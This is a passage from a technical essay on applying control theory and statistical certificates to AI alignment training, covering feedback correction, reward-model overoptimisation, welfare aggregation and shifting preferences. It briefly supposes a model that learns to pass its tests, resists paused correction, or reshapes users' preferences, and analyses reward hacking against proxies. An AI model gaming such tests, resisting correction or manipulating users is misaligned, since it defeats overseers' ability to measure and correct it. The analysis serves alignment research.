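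Perrier responds to the objection that language models are too complex for control theory by arguing that stochastic and robust control were built for uncertain systems. But robust control requires a bound on the uncertainty, and finding one for a language model is a large part of the difficulty. Perrier also argues that minimax methods, which prepare for the worst case, can account for a model that exploits a flawed objective. But these methods protect only against flaws that the designer included among the possible cases.

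Some controllers do not change a model's weights. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes barrier functions and optimal control methods that steer a model away from toxic outputs as it generates text. Any certificates these methods provide apply to states, not parameters. Another survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), lists global guarantees, long-horizon stability and scalability among the areas for future work on such controllers.

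### Feedback while a model keeps changing

*Calibrated Transparency* excludes unbounded self-modification, even though the argument for feedback is most intuitive there. If a model keeps learning after deployment or helps to build its successors, even small errors in its initial values could grow with every round. Repeatedly measuring and correcting these errors could keep them small without an exact theory of how they arise.

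An error of 0.01 that grows by 10% per round reaches about 138 after 100 rounds. If developers measure the error each round and subtract 20% of its size, it shrinks by 10% per round instead. They don't need to know the growth rate precisely, because the same correction works for any growth rate below 20%.

Delayed measurements can make this process unstable. If each correction uses a measurement from five rounds earlier, the error still shrinks to zero, but with a delay of six rounds, it oscillates and the oscillations slowly grow. Developers could avoid the delay by pausing after each round until the test results are in, if they control the process and the model doesn't resist.

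The squared error in the example is a Lyapunov function when there is no delay, but the argument doesn't provide one for a real model. Someone would still have to define the error, find tests that detect it in every direction in which values can drift, and show that retraining reliably reduces it. Feedback corrects only the measured error, so a model that learned to pass the tests would not be corrected.

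### Attractors for good behaviour

An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from everywhere nearby. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) use the term to argue that alignment research concentrates too much on preventing harm. They describe failures such as sycophancy and manipulation as negative attractors, and safety rules as pushing the model away from them. Avoiding these failures still leaves a large middle region where behaviour is "not-unsafe" but doesn't reliably help anyone. They want training to create positive attractors, stable patterns of behaviour that support human flourishing.

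The distinction resembles the one between barrier functions, which keep a system out of bad regions, and Lyapunov functions. But Laukkonen and colleagues introduce their attractors with an illustration and give neither an equation for how behaviour changes nor a function that must decrease. A formal version would have to specify both, along with the region from which the system converges to each attractor.

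It would also have to allow for the plurality they want. They envisage different positive attractors for different contexts and communities, and warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. The welfare gap is such an objective. A smooth V with two separate low points also has a stationary point between them, as in the earlier example with two people. A certificate could therefore cover the region around each attractor, but no single V could decrease everywhere outside the attractors.

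*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an equation for a much smaller case, a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected response. It treats training as attraction to the preferred response and repulsion from the rejected one. Each training method changes m, the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, at a rate w(m).

For the IPO method, w(m) = τ − 2τ²m, where τ is a setting. The margin converges to m* = 1/(2τ), and V = (m − m*)² falls at the rate 4τ²V, so V is an explicit certificate that m* is an attractor. For DPO, the more common method, w(m) is always positive, so the margin keeps growing, ever more slowly, without settling at a finite value.

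The equation covers two responses to one prompt, so it leaves out how training on that pair affects the model's other answers. It also takes the preference label as given. If raters chose the response that is worse for people, IPO would train the model to favour that response by the same margin, and V would fall at the same rate.

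## Measuring welfare: sampling error and imperfect proxies

Even with honest raters, a trainer can only estimate welfare from a limited number of ratings, often through a reward model trained on them. Before estimating it, the trainer must decide how to combine the interests of different people.

### How many ratings an update needs

Suppose raters score the old and the new policy's responses to the same prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair of scores then differs by at most 1 either way. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average difference in n independent pairs exceeds the true difference by t or more is at most e^(−nt²/2). Setting this to 5% gives

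n = 2 ln 20/t²,

or about 59,900 pairs for a margin of t = 0.01. If the trainer accepts the update only when the average improvement is above 0.01, an update that doesn't improve welfare has at most a 5% chance of passing. An update that improves welfare by exactly 0.01 passes only about half the time, and the true improvement has to be 0.02 before the inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing.

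Detecting an improvement requires more pairs as training succeeds. If each update removes 10% of the welfare gap, the improvement shrinks in proportion to the gap, and the number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the improvement.

| Welfare gap V | 10% of the gap | Pairs for a margin of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 59,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 6 million |

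A trainer who can sample at most 59,900 pairs per update will therefore reject most such updates once V is below 0.1. Sampling error limits how low V can go even if the updates are perfect.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every pair differs by the full 1. If only one pair in ten differs at all, a normal approximation needs about 2,700 pairs for the same margin. But that approximation can fail when rare, large differences matter, which are the most important cases for a safety test to catch.

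*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a training algorithm based on such a test. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It adopts the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on the policy's expected reward is at least as high as a baseline. Otherwise it returns no solution.

The recorded runs come from older policies, so the algorithm weights each run's reward by the product of the ratios of new to old action probabilities, as MSACL does, but without a cap. If the new policy is 20% more likely to take each of the 20 actions in a run, that run's reward is multiplied by about 38. A few runs can therefore dominate the average, which makes the bound hard to compute. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute it. A concentration inequality needs no extra assumptions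 but gives a very conservative bound, a t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates the average's distribution by resampling the data.

On a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the algorithm could accept an improvement after 900 runs using the concentration inequality, or after 400 with a more careful choice of candidate. Using the bootstrap, it could do so after as few as 50. Across all methods, it wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials on this problem, compared with an allowed rate of 5%, and in none on the other two problems, one of which used a company's real advertising data.

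In these experiments the baseline was the estimated reward of the initial policy, so a later policy could be worse than the one before it and still pass. The rule therefore doesn't ensure that the welfare gap falls at each update. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the current policy as the baseline instead, but compares a lower bound on the candidate's performance with a point estimate of the current policy's performance. If that estimate is too low by chance, a worse candidate can pass. A confidence bound on the difference in performance between the two policies, like the one for paired scores, avoids this problem.

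### Testing many updates

Training involves many updates, and each test is another chance of error. If 1,000 updates have no effect on welfare and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, where δ is the error rate of a single test. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

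Testing each update more strictly solves this. To keep the total chance of error over 1,000 updates at 5%, the trainer can test each at 0.005%. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 198,000 pairs per test for a margin of 0.01, only 3.3 times as many as before. Each test also needs fresh data, which raises the total much more, to about 198 million pairs for the whole run.

Reusing one test set takes less data but biases the results. After the first test, the trainer chooses later updates based on the outcome, which depends partly on the peculiarities of that test set. Thomas and colleagues have one version of their algorithm that discards the test data after each accepted policy and another that keeps them. They recommend keeping the data in practice because they expect the bias to be small and the growing test set to help a lot, but their proof covers only the version that discards them.

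Machine-learning competitions face the same problem when participants submit many models and see each one's score on a hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes limiting what participants learn. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the rule, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin η. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with η = 0.01 the best score can improve at most 100 times. For every other submission, participants learn only that it didn't beat the best score by η, which makes it much harder to fit a model to the test set.

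According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), this rule keeps the error within ε with on the order of M/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. For one account and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a million samples, compared with 10,000 (1/ε²) for a single evaluation. If the hidden constants are moderate, a trainer who reports test results to the rest of the training process this way could test a long run of updates with far fewer than 198 million pairs.

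### Certificates from an estimated decrease

A trainer may also have to estimate how much a Lyapunov function falls. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, prove how errors in this estimate weaken a certificate. Their policies control the distribution of a system's states, for instance how often a robot runs at each speed. A list of numbers ω describes the current distribution, ω* describes the target distribution, and V(ω) is a Lyapunov function.

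Suppose that the estimated change in V is at most −σ(r) at every ω in some region, where r is the distance from ω to ω* and σ grows with r. Two errors can spoil this. The first, e₁, is the largest difference between the estimated and true change in V anywhere in the region. The second, e₂, arises because the policy has to act on an estimate of ω, and is the most that this can change the next value of V. If the system also stays in the region, the true change satisfies

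V(ωₜ₊₁) − V(ωₜ) ≤ −σ(r) + e₁ + e₂.

For example, let σ(r) = 0.2r, e₁ = 0.01 and e₂ = 0.03. V then falls whenever r is above 0.2, but closer to the target the theorem no longer guarantees a decrease.

Both error bounds must hold throughout the region with high probability, and the bound on the estimate of ω must hold at all future times. This is a strong requirement. If each estimate had independent Gaussian noise, for example, the error would eventually exceed any fixed bound.

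The certificate covers a fixed policy, and Shen and colleagues state that stability during policy updates needs further analysis. But the same reasoning applies to a single update. The trainer knows θ exactly, so e₂ is zero, and e₁ is the sampling margin from the paired ratings. An update whose estimated improvement exceeds that margin lowers the welfare gap at the chosen confidence level.

Shen and colleagues checked their certificates numerically on a linear system with one state variable. They also trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, to keep its speed within a target band. Without sensor noise, their best method kept recent speeds and body angles close to the target in 99% of later time steps, compared with 23% for a standard method with the same speed limit. The standard method was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained on the target. The researchers did not establish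 a certificate for any of the robot's policies.

### When the proxy rises and welfare falls

Collecting tens of thousands of human ratings for each update is too expensive for most training runs, so trainers collect ratings once, train a reward model on them, and use its score as a proxy for welfare. Sampling error shrinks with more data, but optimising the proxy score pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

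Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

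R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula gives the following values.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.72, returns to its starting value at d = 7.39, and then falls below it. The proxy's score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score, but at large distances it grew roughly in proportion to d. The gap between the proxy's score and its maximum would therefore pass as a Lyapunov function for the whole run, even while the true reward falls.

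The formula is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they fitted d(a − bd). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

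The earlier analysis of biased gradients found that a bias of at most B left a floor of B²/(2μ). Over-optimisation can be worse, because the true reward would fall without limit if the formula for reinforcement learning held at every distance. No fixed B allows this under gradient domination, so the proxy's error would have to grow as the policy moves away from where the ratings were collected.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall either. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses whose proxy score is 10 above average then raises the true reward by 5 on average, and stronger selection never lowers it. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors in their proxies must have had a different distribution or a different cause.

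In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the true reward at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

Early stopping works if the trainer knows when to stop. In the example, the exact point matters little, because the true reward stays within 0.06 of its peak from d = 2 to d = 3.5. But the trainer can't tell from the proxy that the peak has passed, only from new human ratings. For example, the trainer could use the proxy to choose updates and accept them only if they pass a test on new ratings. The number of ratings needed then depends on how often the trainer tests, so testing every thousand updates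 may be feasible even if testing each one isn't.

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. DPO and similar methods learn directly from preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula relates d to how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's responses. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence that this rate rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. The paper also tested a correction for response length, since models often learn that longer answers score better. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

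### More ratings, more room to optimise

If a proxy becomes unreliable far from its data, more data should allow a larger KL budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much larger. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget K, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then improve the average reward by more than

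s√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

One term comes from the KL budget, because a policy with a small budget can't shift much probability to the best responses. The other comes from the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M responses, so the trainer knows nothing about the rest. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, and a KL budget larger than ln(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit.

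The useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by 37%, from 3.8s to 5.2s.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest true reward that each proxy could reach with best-of-N sampling or by reweighting a fixed set of responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and one proportional to M explained 57.1%. Only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence against the ln M curve. The number of prompts always increased with the number of comparisons, so the tests can't show which of the two helped. The tests also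 used no human raters and didn't update a policy's parameters.

The theory explains why improvement stops but not why welfare falls. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so a larger KL budget never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are overconfident about unfamiliar responses, which the usual remedies try to correct. One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If three models rate a strange response 5, 5 and 1, it receives a score of 1 instead of the average, 3.7.

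Aouad and colleagues did not test these remedies, but they cite earlier studies in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. Taking the lowest of several scores does not protect against a mistake that all the models make, which may happen if they learned from the same ratings.

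Ideally, a certificate would use a proxy that optimisation could never exploit. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that this requirement is very restrictive, because any nontrivial proxy that meets it must rank the policies in the same order as the true reward.

### Whose welfare counts for how much

Even perfect ratings leave open how to combine them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use the power mean from social choice theory. If N people have positive welfare levels u₁, …, u_N, it is

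W_q = ((u₁^q + … + u_N^q)/N)^(1/q).

The number q sets how much weight W gives to the worst-off. With q = 1, W is the ordinary average. W approaches the geometric mean as q approaches 0, and the welfare of the worst-off person as q goes to minus infinity. Berdoz and Wattenhofer cite results showing that, under some standard conditions, power means cover all the reasonable options.

Suppose an update moves two people from welfare levels (4, 4) to (10, 3).

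| q | W before | W after | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 4 | 6.5 | accepts |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4 | 5.5 | accepts |
| −1 | 4 | 4.6 | accepts |
| −3 | 4 | 3.7 | rejects |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 4 | 3 | rejects |

The conclusion changes at about q = −2.2. The welfare gap is a valid Lyapunov function for each q, and the mathematics of certificates gives no reason to prefer one value of q over another.

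The choice between the average and the geometric mean depends partly on what the ratings mean. An average is meaningful only if a point of welfare is worth the same to everyone. If the second person's scale had ten times as many points, the same update would go from (4, 40) to (10, 30). The average would fall from 22 to 20, and the certificate would reject an update it had accepted. The geometric mean would still rise, because rescaling one person's ratings multiplies it by the same factor before and after the update.

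Concern for the worst-off also makes welfare harder to measure. A survey of 1,000 out of a million people gives a good estimate of the average, but it has a 99.9% chance of missing the worst-off person. Like the maximum norm in Q-learning, the minimum has corners at ties, such as (4, 4), and needs a smooth substitute, such as a power mean with a very negative q.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

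Berdoz and Wattenhofer then ask whether an AI system that makes decisions for a society could come with a guarantee. They define a policy's welfare as the discounted sum of W_q over all future states. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, in any given state, the gap between its welfare and the best attainable is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee applies to the final policy and does not require the gap to decrease along the way.

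To achieve it, the system needs a world model that predicts how each action changes society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists for any finite q if, for every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's is less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁶/(8r²),

where γ is the discount factor and r is the range of possible welfare levels. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, total welfare can vary by 10. To come within ε = 1 of the best policy, the KL divergence must be below 0.000000125. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any event can then be wrong by at most 0.025 percentage points. Nobody can predict the effects of a tax reform that well, and checking the condition would require knowing the true probabilities.

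The policy in the proof plans by simulation. For each possible action, it draws many possible next states from the world model, asks a sample of people to rate them, and repeats the process from each of those states. It then takes the action with the best estimated future. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy computable because the number of simulations doesn't depend on how many states exist, but it is impractical to run. Even with a perfect world model and only two actions, the theorem's settings for the example above require looking 64 steps ahead and simulating more than 10⁷⁰⁰ states.

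Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, and offer a weaker guarantee. A policy is *safe* if, from every state its actions lead to, the best policy could still reach an expected welfare of ω. To make an existing system safe, one estimates the value of each action and blocks any action whose estimate falls below a threshold, much as a shield blocks a robot arm's unsafe actions.

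The threshold includes a margin for errors in the world model, and this margin grows quickly. With the ordinary average, welfare levels from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5, an action needs an estimated value of at least 5.5 out of a possible 10 if the model has no errors. A KL divergence of 0.001 adds about 4.5, which raises the threshold to 9.97 before any allowance for sampling error, so the filter would block nearly every action. Even an action that passes only keeps a good future possible, and the system may later choose a much worse one.

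### Preferences that change

Both guarantees assume that people's preferences stay the same, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer say it's unclear how to model preferences that change. Thomas and colleagues note that their confidence bounds are only approximate if the environment changes over time.

Suppose preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the policy, raising the welfare gap by at most h between updates. The expected-decrease condition then needs only an extra h, so the next gap is on average at most (1 − α)V + c + h. The error floor rises from c/α to (c + h)/α, which means training can follow slowly changing preferences but never fully catches up. With α = 0.1, c = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the floor rises from 5 to 8.

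Drift also limits how many ratings a trainer can usefully collect. At 1,000 pairs a day, a test with 59,900 pairs takes 60 days, and by then the first ratings are two months old. Using only recent ratings reduces the bias from drift but increases the sampling error.

A policy that changes what people want is a harder case. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such changes are normal. They cite evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. They also cite evidence that people judge a medical treatment differently when its results are stated as survival instead of mortality. In their view, people form many preferences through interaction, including with AI systems such as video recommenders and chatbot companions. They propose treating alignment as the control of how preferences develop.

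A falling welfare gap can mean that the policy has improved or that the user has adapted to it. Let m be what a user wants, θ what the policy provides, and V = (θ − m)² the welfare gap. Suppose θ = 10 and m = 0, so that V = 100. The trainer never changes θ, but each round of use moves m a tenth of the way towards θ. V falls by 19% per round and is about 12 after ten rounds. V therefore meets the decrease condition even though the policy hasn't improved, and the gap measured by the user's original preferences is still 100.

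Measuring welfare by the original preferences would expose this, but it would also count every change of mind as an error. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often for good reasons. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. A Lyapunov function for this problem would have to depend on m as well as θ, and its target would have to specify which changes in m are acceptable.

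A cautious trainer could use a rule that accepts an update only if it raises welfare under both the old and the new preferences. In the example, the policy would then get no credit for changing the user. But the rule would also block an update that helps a student who has come to enjoy a difficult subject, if the student would have disliked it before. The values of θ and m can be the same in both cases, so the trainer also needs to know how the preference changed.
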